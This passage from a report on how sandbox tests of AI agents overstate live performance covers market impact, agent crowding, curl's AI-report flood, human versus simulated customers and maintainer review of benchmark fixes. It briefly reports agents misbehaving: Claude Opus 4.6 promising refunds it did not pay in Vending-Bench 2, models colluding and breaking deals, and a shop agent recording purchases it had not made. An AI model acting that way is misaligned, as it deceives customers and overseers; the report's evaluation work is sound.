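A sandbox also assumes that the tool will accept what the agent sends. That assumption failed in the multilingual test described earlier, where GPT-5's error rate more than doubled because it put Chinese words in fields that accepted only English. For that test, *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) translated the users' requests and left the tools in English. Understanding Chinese was rarely the main problem. When the paper translated the requests but kept the needed values in English, GPT-5 made fewer errors, and some models did as well as they had on fully English requests.

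Liu and colleagues' error rates for other languages fit this explanation. DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 10% of English requests, 49.5% of Chinese ones and only 18% of Igbo ones, though Igbo has far less training data. Luo and colleagues found that models seldom copied Igbo words into the fields but misunderstood more of the requests.

These rates depend on strict grading, which counts a harmless synonym as an error. A tool that accepts Chinese place names would turn some of the failures into successes. The reverse happens in an example from *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), where a Spanish request to a food-ordering tool fails because the model fills in the values in English. The tester therefore has to check calls against the interface the company actually uses. Luo and colleagues tried telling models to use English, translating requests beforehand, and translating the values afterwards.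 All three reduced the language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought performance back to the English level.

### Running the variations

The procedure starts with a list of what the sandbox assumes about carrying out actions, and a way to break each assumption.

| Sandbox assumption | Variation |
|---|---|
| Tools answer at once | Delay some answers and let some calls time out |
| Answers are complete and current | Remove fields or return old data |
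| The agent has permission | Refuse access to a tool it needs |
| Requests are unlimited | Reject calls above the real limit |
| The interface stays the same | Rename a parameter |
| Users write in English | Translate the requests and leave the tools unchanged |

The tester runs the clean version, then each variation alone, then all of them together. For six assumptions, this takes eight settings, while testing every combination would take 64. The combined run matters because faults can interact. An agent may handle timeouts by retrying and a rate limit by waiting, but when both occur, its retries may use up the limit.

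Every agent should face the same faults on the same tasks. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) ensures this by storing a plan of faults with each task and replaying it for every agent. The tester should also confirm that each variation has an effect. In Xue's main experiment, the accounts were too small to reach either the 5% or the 1% volume limit, so the two settings were effectively the same test. Their agreement scores of 0.21 and 0.27 differed only because a language model gave different answers when asked again. Repeating the clean run shows how large such chance differences are.

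The report should give each agent's score and rank under every setting, along with how often the faults occurred. Suppose agent A completes 80% of clean tasks and agent B completes 77%, but on tasks with a timeout A completes 66% and B 73%. The ranking reverses, but A is still the better choice unless more than 30% of real tasks include a timeout. The company can look up that share in its server logs.

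## Estimating how the agent's own actions change its environment

A tester can add delays, refusals and fees to a sandbox and still leave out the agent's effects on others. In live use, an agent's orders move prices and its messages take up people's time. These effects grow with how much the agent does, so they can be too small to notice in a test and large after deployment.

### Why recorded prices stay still

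In a backtest, a strategy can buy a quarter of the shares traded in a day without raising the price, because the recorded prices formed without that purchase. More detailed records of the same day wouldn't show the purchase's effect on the price, since they don't include it either.

Some of a trade's impact on the price fades and some lasts. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) separated the two using 29,509 orders in large US companies that Citigroup's traders executed between 2001 and 2003. Permanent impact is the change that remains half an hour after the order's last trade, and they attribute it to what other traders learn from somebody's wish to buy or sell. Temporary impact is the extra a buyer pays to find enough sellers in a short time.

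In their fitted model, buying 10% of a day's volume in IBM permanently raises its price by 0.20%. The rise builds up during the order, so it adds an average of half that, 0.10%, to the price the buyer pays. Temporary impact adds another 0.22% if the order takes a tenth of the day's trading, or 0.08% if it takes half the day. The total cost is 0.32% for the faster order and 0.18% for the slower one.

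A tester can subtract such a cost from a backtested return, but the permanent part also affects later decisions. After the agent buys, the replay keeps showing it prices from a market in which it never bought anything.

### The square-root law

Researchers have found much the same relation between an order's size and its impact in many markets:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the number of shares in the whole order, which traders usually split into smaller pieces. V is the number of shares traded that day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y is a constant close to 1. With Y = 1 and volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order 25 times as large, for 25% of the volume, moves it by 1%, only five times as much.

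The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of stock data. It averaged 0.489, and Y averaged 0.84. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the small difference from a square root is probably an error of the method.

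Almgren and colleagues fitted an exponent of 3/5 and rejected the square root. However, their exponent describes how temporary impact grows with trading speed, while the Tokyo exponent describes how the total price change grows with order size. The two results conflict more over the effect of trading slowly. In Almgren and colleagues' model, a slower order is much cheaper, but Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, found that impact in Tokyo hardly depended on how long an order took.

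Maitrier and colleagues also tested whether orders move prices only because the traders behind them have useful information. They shuffled the traders' identities and assembled artificial orders from the shuffled trades. The price impact of these orders followed the same square-root curve as that of real ones, so even an agent with no insight should expect to move the price against itself.

Their proposed explanation is that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, tend to raise their next offer after selling to a buyer. The market makers may also pass the position among themselves until the price has risen far enough to attract a longer-term seller. The price then drifts part of the way back.

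The law is less certain for very large orders. Most orders in the Tokyo data were for around 0.1% to 1% of the day's volume and orders for 10% were rare, so the 25% example is an extrapolation. Impact also seemed to level off in orders split into more than about 50 pieces.

### Why a small live test can pass and a large deployment fail

A buyer pays less than the full impact on average, because the first shares trade before the price has moved far. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that the price also follows a square root while the order is in progress. The average of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, so the average cost is two thirds of the final price move. For the IBM order above, with the stock's volatility of 1.57%, the average cost is about 0.33%. That almost matches Almgren and colleagues' figure for the fast order but is nearly double the one for the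 slow order.

Suppose an agent can identify when a stock will rise by 0.5%, which is its edge. The stock has 2% volatility and $100 million of trading a day. The table uses Y = 1 and counts only the cost of buying.

| Order | Share of daily volume | Final price move | Average cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.04% | $460 |
| $1 million | 1% | 0.20% | 0.13% | $3,700 |
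| $6.25 million | 6.25% | 0.50% | 0.33% | $10,400 |
| $14.1 million | 14.1% | 0.75% | 0.50% | $0 |
| $25 million | 25% | 1.00% | 0.67% | −$41,700 |

The edge is gone at about 14% of daily volume. Dollar profit peaks at 6.25%, where impact already takes two thirds of the edge. A strategy's capacity is investors' term for the amount of money it can use before costs consume its return.

In a live test with $100,000 orders, using real money and real fills, the agent would keep 92% of its edge. That result would be accurate only for orders of that size. Someone who scaled it up to $25 million orders would expect a profit of about $114,000 on each, but would lose money instead.

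The problem would also be hard to detect in the small test. If the price typically moves by 0.5% while an order executes, a tester needs about 2,500 orders to measure the average cost with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Almgren and colleagues' equations explained less than 1% of the variation in cost between orders. More than a quarter of their orders had a negative cost, because the price happened to move in the trader's favor.

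Capacity is also very sensitive to Y, because the order size at which the edge disappears is proportional to 1/Y². With Sato and Kanazawa's average of 0.84, the edge disappears at about 20% of daily volume. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line. His estimate of Y, however, was 0.69, or 0.34 after he corrected for bias. At 0.34, the formula gives a limit of 122% of daily volume, which is not credible. A deployer can use the law to see how quickly costs grow, but would need records of its own large orders to set a limit with confidence.

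### Crowding

An agent's small order can be part of a large combined order if other traders make the same trade at the same time. Suppose 20 funds each sell 1% of a stock's daily volume. Each sale alone would lower the price by 0.2%. If the market responds to their combined sales as it would to a single order, the price falls by 2% × √0.20, or about 0.9%. Each fund could correctly estimate its own 0.2% impact in testing and still miss most of the fall.

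In the week of August 6, 2007, a number of quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with statistical models, had unprecedented losses. Many held some shares and shorted others so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo (2007) argue in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that at least one large portfolio of this kind was liquidated quickly, probably because its owner needed cash or had to reduce risk. Selling its holdings pushed their prices down, and buying back its shorted shares pushed those prices up. Funds with similar positions lost money on both sides, which gave them a reason to liquidate too.

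In a follow-up of the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) place one burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one between the market's opening and 1 p.m. on August 6. Starting on August 8, market makers withdrew some of their capital, just when other traders most needed it. Khandani and Lo inferred this sequence from simulated strategies and market data, without seeing the funds' own orders, so the first seller's identity and motives remain a hypothesis. The danger to similar portfolios doesn't depend on who sold first or why. A backtest of one fund's strategy would have assumed that no other fund was following it.

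AI agents can crowd into the same trade even faster. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that on March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro, the real-money fleet described earlier, bought the same token within one hour. At the peak they made 441 purchases in a minute. All the agents ran the same language model and had only 12 tokens to choose from. Users could configure the agents, but only the agents could trade, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026).

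Their holdings also became more alike. Of the tokens held by either agent in an average pair, 30% were held by both at the start and 47% by the end. The paper also counts 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents sold within ten minutes, but this is less striking because the fleet averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes.

Nobody ran a comparison group of human traders or mixed models in the same market, so how much of the crowding came from the shared model is unknown. Human traders also rush into fashionable tokens. Seeing the same screen may have contributed too. Agents in the laboratory's second fleet saw a list of the top three gainers, and they picked the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

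The laboratory also replayed 416 recorded situations to several leading models and found that model families differ sharply in how consistently they repeat a choice. Consistency is usually desirable in an agent, but a thousand copies of a very consistent agent are likely to place similar orders. Paper trading would hide the combined effect of those orders on the price, since 1,544 of the second fleet's paper accounts could all buy the token without moving its price.

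### When people change the rules

Outside finance, an agent's actions often use up people's time. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program, used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws. During 2025, people began sending it large numbers of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, a Linux and free software news site, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026, and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports.

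The junk then largely disappeared, but the number of reports rose. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) says the project returned to HackerOne in March and was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began. Removing the reward may have discouraged careless reporters, but the models were also improving, so the two effects are hard to separate.

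Good reports were harder to manage than bad ones, because the maintainers couldn't dismiss them. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. In October about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and a rise in AI-assisted code led the project to limit each contributor to two open proposals at a time. From October 26 it moved reports of low and medium severity to its public tracker, which Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes entirely to the volume of reports. The project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still offers no bounty.

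The maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. On November 5, a scanning service that Anthropic runs, and that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg attributes some of the low confirmation rate to the stricter standard. A sandbox that graded the scanner against curl's older decisions would therefore overstate the scanner's live score, even if the sandbox copied the code perfectly.

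A sandbox score would also leave out the cost of reading the reports. Stenberg's (2026) slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quote a security company's example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000. Some findings also arrive more than once because several people run the same tools on the same code.

The flood came from many unrelated people, so no developer could have discovered it by testing one agent, and it doesn't show that one company's deployment would overwhelm a project. But the maintainers' limits apply to every newcomer, including careful ones. If each review takes a week, an agent that can produce 50 good code changes a week will complete about two a week at curl.

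Waiting times also grow differently from market impact. Suppose a team can handle eight reports a day and already receives five. In the simplest queueing model, where reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to completion is

1 / (reports handled per day − reports arriving per day),

which is a third of a day. A pilot agent that adds one report every four days raises this to 0.36 days, which nobody would notice. At ten times the pilot's volume it becomes two days, and at 12 times the team never catches up.

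Under the square-root law, a test at a tenth of the planned size would have about a third of the full impact. In the queue, the same test produces less than 2% of the full increase in waiting time, so a deployer can't apply the growth curve from finance to a help desk.

### Simulators that respond

The simplest way to make recorded prices respond is to add a charge that grows with the size of the agent's order. TradeArena's impact charge, described earlier, is 0.15 times the order's share of the volume in a bar. With daily bars and 2% volatility, this charge is below the average cost under the square-root law for orders smaller than about 0.8% of volume, and above it for larger ones. At 5% of volume, the simulator's default limit, the charge is 0.75%, compared with 0.30% under the law. Such a charge changes only what the agent pays, and the other traders' recorded actions stay the same.

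ABIDES, an open-source market simulator, replaces the recording with programmed traders. Some buy when the price is below their estimate of the share's value, some follow trends, some trade at random, and market makers quote prices to all of them. A simulated exchange matches their orders. If the tested agent makes a large purchase, it uses up offers, the price rises, and the programmed traders react to the new price. Several copies of the agent can trade in the same market, so this kind of simulator can show both impact and crowding.

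But the tester chooses how the simulated traders react. A large purchase attracts sellers if there are many value traders, and the price soon returns to its earlier level. If there are many trend followers, the same purchase attracts more buyers, and the agent may even appear to profit from the price rise it caused. The tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, even though both markets respond to its trades.

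Even simple cost models can produce very different estimates. Alpha Architect, a firm that builds stock indexes, compared estimates of how much money investors can put into momentum strategies before costs use up the returns. One study based on public trading data put the limit at $5.81 billion, while Frazzini and colleagues, using a money manager's own records, put it at $56.16 billion.

They also checked the rival cost models against a portfolio with known costs. A model based on public data implied that a fund tracking the S&P 500 index would spend 0.63% a year on trading, and theirs implied 0.06%. Two actual index funds spent 0.07% and 0.12%. This is good evidence for the lower cost estimates for large companies' shares, though index funds trade much less than momentum strategies do.

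A tester can check a responsive simulator in the same way, by seeing whether it reproduces something already measured. In a market simulator, orders for 1%, 4% and 16% of daily volume should move the price by amounts in the ratio 1:2:4, and the price should then return part of the way. In a help desk simulator, waiting times should match the real ones on past busy days. A simulator that passes may still model a crisis wrongly. For example, if its market makers are set to always quote prices, it cannot reproduce the withdrawal of market makers that Khandani and Lo found in August 2007.

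### Testing at several scales and with many copies

A tester can first run the agent at, for example, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of its planned volume, in an environment with realistic limits on supplies and staff time. The tester can then compare the value of each action, the waiting time, and the burden on everyone else across these runs. If the value falls as volume rises, the tester can estimate the agent's capacity. If the value stays constant, the tester has found no impact up to the largest volume tried, but still doesn't know what happens at larger volumes.

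Many copies of the agent should then run in one shared environment. Most agent tests reset the environment before each trial, so the copies can't affect each other. If 100 copies of a booking agent each look for the cheapest flight, and ten seats remain at the lowest fare, all 100 can succeed in separate sandboxes. In a shared one, ten get that fare and the other 90 have to find something else. Comparing the separate and shared results on the same tasks shows how much crowding reduces performance.

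The tester should also record how often copies choose the same action within a short time, and repeat the run with staggered starting times or a mixture of models. If the crowding disappears, the deployer can adopt the same change as an easy remedy. If it remains, the cause may be the tools or information that all the agents share, as with the list of top gainers.

Other companies' agents will use the same flights, help desks and markets, so the shared run should include some of those agents too. The tester has to guess how many, and should try several numbers. The tester can also ask the people who run the live system how many requests they can handle and what they would do if they received more. For curl, a sandbox built in 2025 would have had the wrong rules by the following autumn. A current copy of the project's contribution limits would have improved the forecast more than a better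 model of its code.

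## Replacing simulated people with real ones

The curl maintainers changed their rules in response to AI-written reports, but people can also hurt an agent's results just by choosing when to deal with it. Traders use the term adverse selection for the loss from dealing with parties who trade with you mainly when the deal is bad for you.

### Orders that fill at the wrong time

Anyone who leaves a limit order waiting on an exchange runs this risk. Suppose a share's bid is $10.00, its ask is $10.01, and a trader places an order to buy at $10.00. The order joins a queue behind other buy orders at that price. If the price rises, the order may go unfilled, but if the price is about to fall, sellers fill every buy order at $10.00, including this one.

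*The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* (DeLise, 2024) reports a test in which a paper trading program kept small orders at the best bid and ask for US Treasury futures for seven hours in November 2023. The orders filled in 99% of the seconds when the price moved against them, but in only 1.8% of the other seconds.

The table applies those rates to the $10.00 order over 10,000 seconds, with price moves as frequent as in DeLise's data. Profit is the midpoint between bid and ask at the end of the second, minus the $10.00 paid.

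| Price during the second | Seconds | Fills | Profit per fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls one cent | 173 | 171 | −0.5 cents |
| Stays the same | 9,654 | 174 | +0.5 cents |
| Rises one cent | 173 | 3 | +1.5 cents |

The 348 fills earn about six cents in total. A simulator that produced the same number of fills at random moments would show a profit of about $1.74, because the average fill would earn half a cent.

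Random fills of this kind are common in academic models of trading. In *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, Lalor and Swishchuk (2024) tested a textbook strategy whose original simulator draws fills and price changes independently. In their version, every waiting order filled when the price moved through it, and only 20% of the other possible fills happened. The strategy had done reasonably well in the original simulator and did much worse in theirs. They chose 20% as a rough match to what they had seen on the paper trading platform DeLise used, where 767 of 941 fills in S&P 500 futures came just before the price moved against the trade.

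Both sets of fill rates come from simulated orders on single days, so the exact numbers may not hold in other markets. The mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers, because the best ask can't drop to $10.00 while an offer to buy at $10.00 is still waiting.

Simulated customers often resemble random fills, because they arrive on the test's schedule whether or not the deal is bad for the agent.

### 451 people in place of simulated customers

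τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the simulated customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the agent company policies to follow. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and awards a reward of 1 or 0.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 paid participants. Three groups each worked through the same 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the grading stayed the same. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the top ones.

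The 14-point difference is therefore the gap for the most lenient simulators, and the typical gap is smaller. Four models that developers had trained to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6%, but their behavior was not especially human. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates to the models' trouble following complex instructions, so a simulator can evidently produce a low success rate without being realistic.

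The general-purpose models made the agent's work easier. They volunteered information early and in full sentences, while people tended to give it in fragments and only when asked. In the air purifier task, a participant who typed just a name and postal code needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a polite expression in about 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

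The models also pushed back less. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, a participant kept saying it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologized for not knowing the right one and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation it had found.

These habits plausibly explain the higher success rates, but Zhou and colleagues didn't change them one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. When they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its share of polite messages on 50 tasks fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the average difference between its success rates and people's, across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points. A tester who rewrites a simulated customer's instructions to make it sound more human should also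 check that the success rates move closer to people's.

### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successes, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. If 63.6% of the 495 conversations had a reward of 1, the participants' judgments would give a similar overall success rate of about 68%. But their judgments would have conflicted with the reward in about 230 conversations, nearly half.

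Neither the customer's verdict nor the code's is always right. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has refunded the wrong item. The code accepts only one final database state, although another might satisfy the customer just as well. It also can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. Other researchers have found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards, which probably account for part of the disagreement.

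Having a language model fill in the customer's survey doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than the participants did on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on task completion.

The success rate with people also has limits. The participants were playing customers and had no real purchase to return. They all lived in the United States and talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues tested a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only with simulated customers. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, this filter rejected six of the 40 that one researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject messy conversations, the agent's true success rate with people would probably be lower than 63.6%.

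### Errors that cancel out

Two months earlier, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had compared people with simulated customers on τ-bench in *Lost in Simulation*, and found errors in both directions. Their agent was GPT-4o. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and grouped the tasks by number of successes. They then gave three tasks from each of the six groups, from no successes to five, to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

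With American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks that it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of those with a 60% simulated success rate. Averaged over the six levels of simulated success, it completed 45.2% of tasks with people and, by construction, 50% in simulation, but the typical difference within a level was 15 points. A deployer who looked only at the averages would think the simulator was fairly accurate and misjudge which requests the agent can handle.

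Some of the surprising result on the hardest tasks probably comes from sorting the tasks by score. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). Tasks chosen because they scored zero would therefore tend to score higher in any new set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. Sorting is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks at that level, one unusual task could shift the result a lot.

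The studies are reasonably consistent with each other. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger agent than GPT-4o, so fewer tasks would be hard for it, and the overstated scores on easier tasks would outweigh the understated scores on hard ones.

Conversations with real people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones, and the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the real ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect what happens when a customer misreads a question or leaves out half of the request.

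The agent's success rate also varied with who the users were. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The choice of simulator changed the result too. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

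### A simulated shop and a real one

Customers of a real shop can gain from an agent's errors, unlike the participants in the τ-bench studies. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has run both simulated and real shops. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent runs a vending machine business and software plays the customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for a person who played the same game, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*.

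In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees could message the agent to request products and discuss prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it resumed them within days.

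The agent's prices worked much like limit orders that anyone could accept. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, and employees gladly bought them at a loss to the shop. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a batch of cubes to resell for less than it had paid. Nobody had the same reason to buy its $3.00 Coke Zero, because a fridge beside the shop held the same drink for free. Simulated customers who bought at random would have bought some overpriced items as well as underpriced ones. The agent also missed good deals, including an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

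Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, told PYMNTS that human customers were the biggest reason for the difference between the simulation and the shop. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of customers, because the models, tools and products also differed. PYMNTS's figure also comes from the best performer among several models. Many of Anthropic's employees deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave, and customers in an ordinary office might well have treated it better.

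| Test | Agent | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated | Net worth of $2,218 |
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated | $8,017 after one simulated year |

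For the second phase, Andon Labs and Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was making the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the improvement also came from customers growing tired of pressing for deals, and an agent looks more robust than it is when its testers stop trying to fool it.

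Employees who kept trying still succeeded. One nearly got the agents to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Another convinced the shopkeeping agent, without evidence, that staff had elected a colleague as chief executive. Anthropic then invited Wall Street Journal reporters to test the system in their newsroom. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The OECD incident record *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* puts losses from trials in offices and newsrooms at more than $1,000.

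By June 2026, Petersson doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than the agent did. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a new trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead to get an improper request approved. A similar trick had worked in 2025, but this agent rejected it. The new group did expose a different weakness. With dozens of requests arriving at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded some purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

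Andon Labs has used its experience with real shops to make the simulation harsher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, says the additions in Vending-Bench 2 include hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Epoch AI also reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year.

Claude Opus 4.6 ended that year with $8,017, partly because it promised refunds to simulated customers and didn't pay them, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. A real customer could complain to the bank or tell colleagues to shop elsewhere, so a live shop might not keep that money for long. In a later run against two rival models, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition changes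 the task, so the increase doesn't measure progress between the two models.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A coding agent's work has to satisfy the maintainers who decide whether to merge it into the project. Most coding benchmarks use automated tests in place of the maintainers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent's fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

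METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers of three of those projects review 296 fixes by five AI models for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. The models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve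 the problem.

Each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. Some rejected fixes might have needed only a small correction. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and current models may do better.

Larger changes may widen the gap. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. Humans had changed more than 500 lines on average to complete those tasks, compared with about 17 in the later study. The two studies also had different reviewers, so size may not be the only reason.

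FrontierCode, a more recent benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, builds maintainers' standards into its grading. More than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for what they would merge. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). That score doesn't show how much automated tests overstate acceptance, because Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty and Hyrax gives no test-only score for comparison.

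Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 problems. At least on SWE-bench Verified, tests seem to err more by accepting bad fixes than by rejecting good ones.

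Maintainers may also judge a change differently when they know an agent wrote it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined proposed changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Within the same project, maintainers merged openly agent-written proposals less often than human ones for nearly every type of change. This pattern did not appear when developers had used an agent without disclosing it. Maintainers may examine labeled proposals more closely, or developers may check them less carefully before submitting. In either case, METR's blind reviews could overstate how often maintainers would accept work labeled as an agent's.

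### Choosing tasks for real people

Testing every task with people would be slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The tester can then report whether the agents still rank in the same order.

Suppose a company sorts its sandbox tasks into easy, moderate and hard groups by the agent's simulated success rate. It picks ten tasks at random from each group and has three people attempt each one, for 90 conversations. It then weights each group's results by the group's share of live requests.

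| Simulated difficulty | Share of live requests | Success with simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| Moderate | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 76% | 66% |

The gap is ten points. Without the weights, success with people would average 52%, and the gap from the sandbox's 76% would appear to be 24 points. The easy tasks are so common that they contribute as much to the gap as the moderate ones, so the company shouldn't skip them just because the agent seems to handle them well.

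The simulated success rates in the table should come from new runs, not the ones used to sort the tasks. Otherwise, the hard tasks will look too hard and the easy ones too easy, as may have happened in Seshadri and colleagues' study. For a fixed number of conversations, adding tasks usually makes the average more precise than adding people per task does, though some tasks must be tried by more than one person to see how much people differ. The number of conversations needed depends on how precise the discount has to be.

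The participants should resemble the people who will use the agent, including in dialect and age. Some should also have a reason to exploit it. A tester could let them keep part of any undeserved refund they obtain, which would bring adverse selection into the test at a limited cost. The tester should also replace participants regularly, before they lose interest as Anthropic's employees did.

The tester should record both the customer's verdict and the state of the database, and have a third person examine the cases where the two conflict. If experts judge the work, they should also review some human work that a company or project has already accepted, without knowing which work is human. If METR had left out the 47 human fixes, it would have blamed the models for the full 35-point difference.

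## Checking whether the agent knows the answers or recognises the test

An agent can pass a test because it has information that it won't have in live use. Investors call this look-ahead bias, which means testing with information that was not available at the simulated date. That information can come from the test data or from the model's own training.

### Evening news in a morning trade

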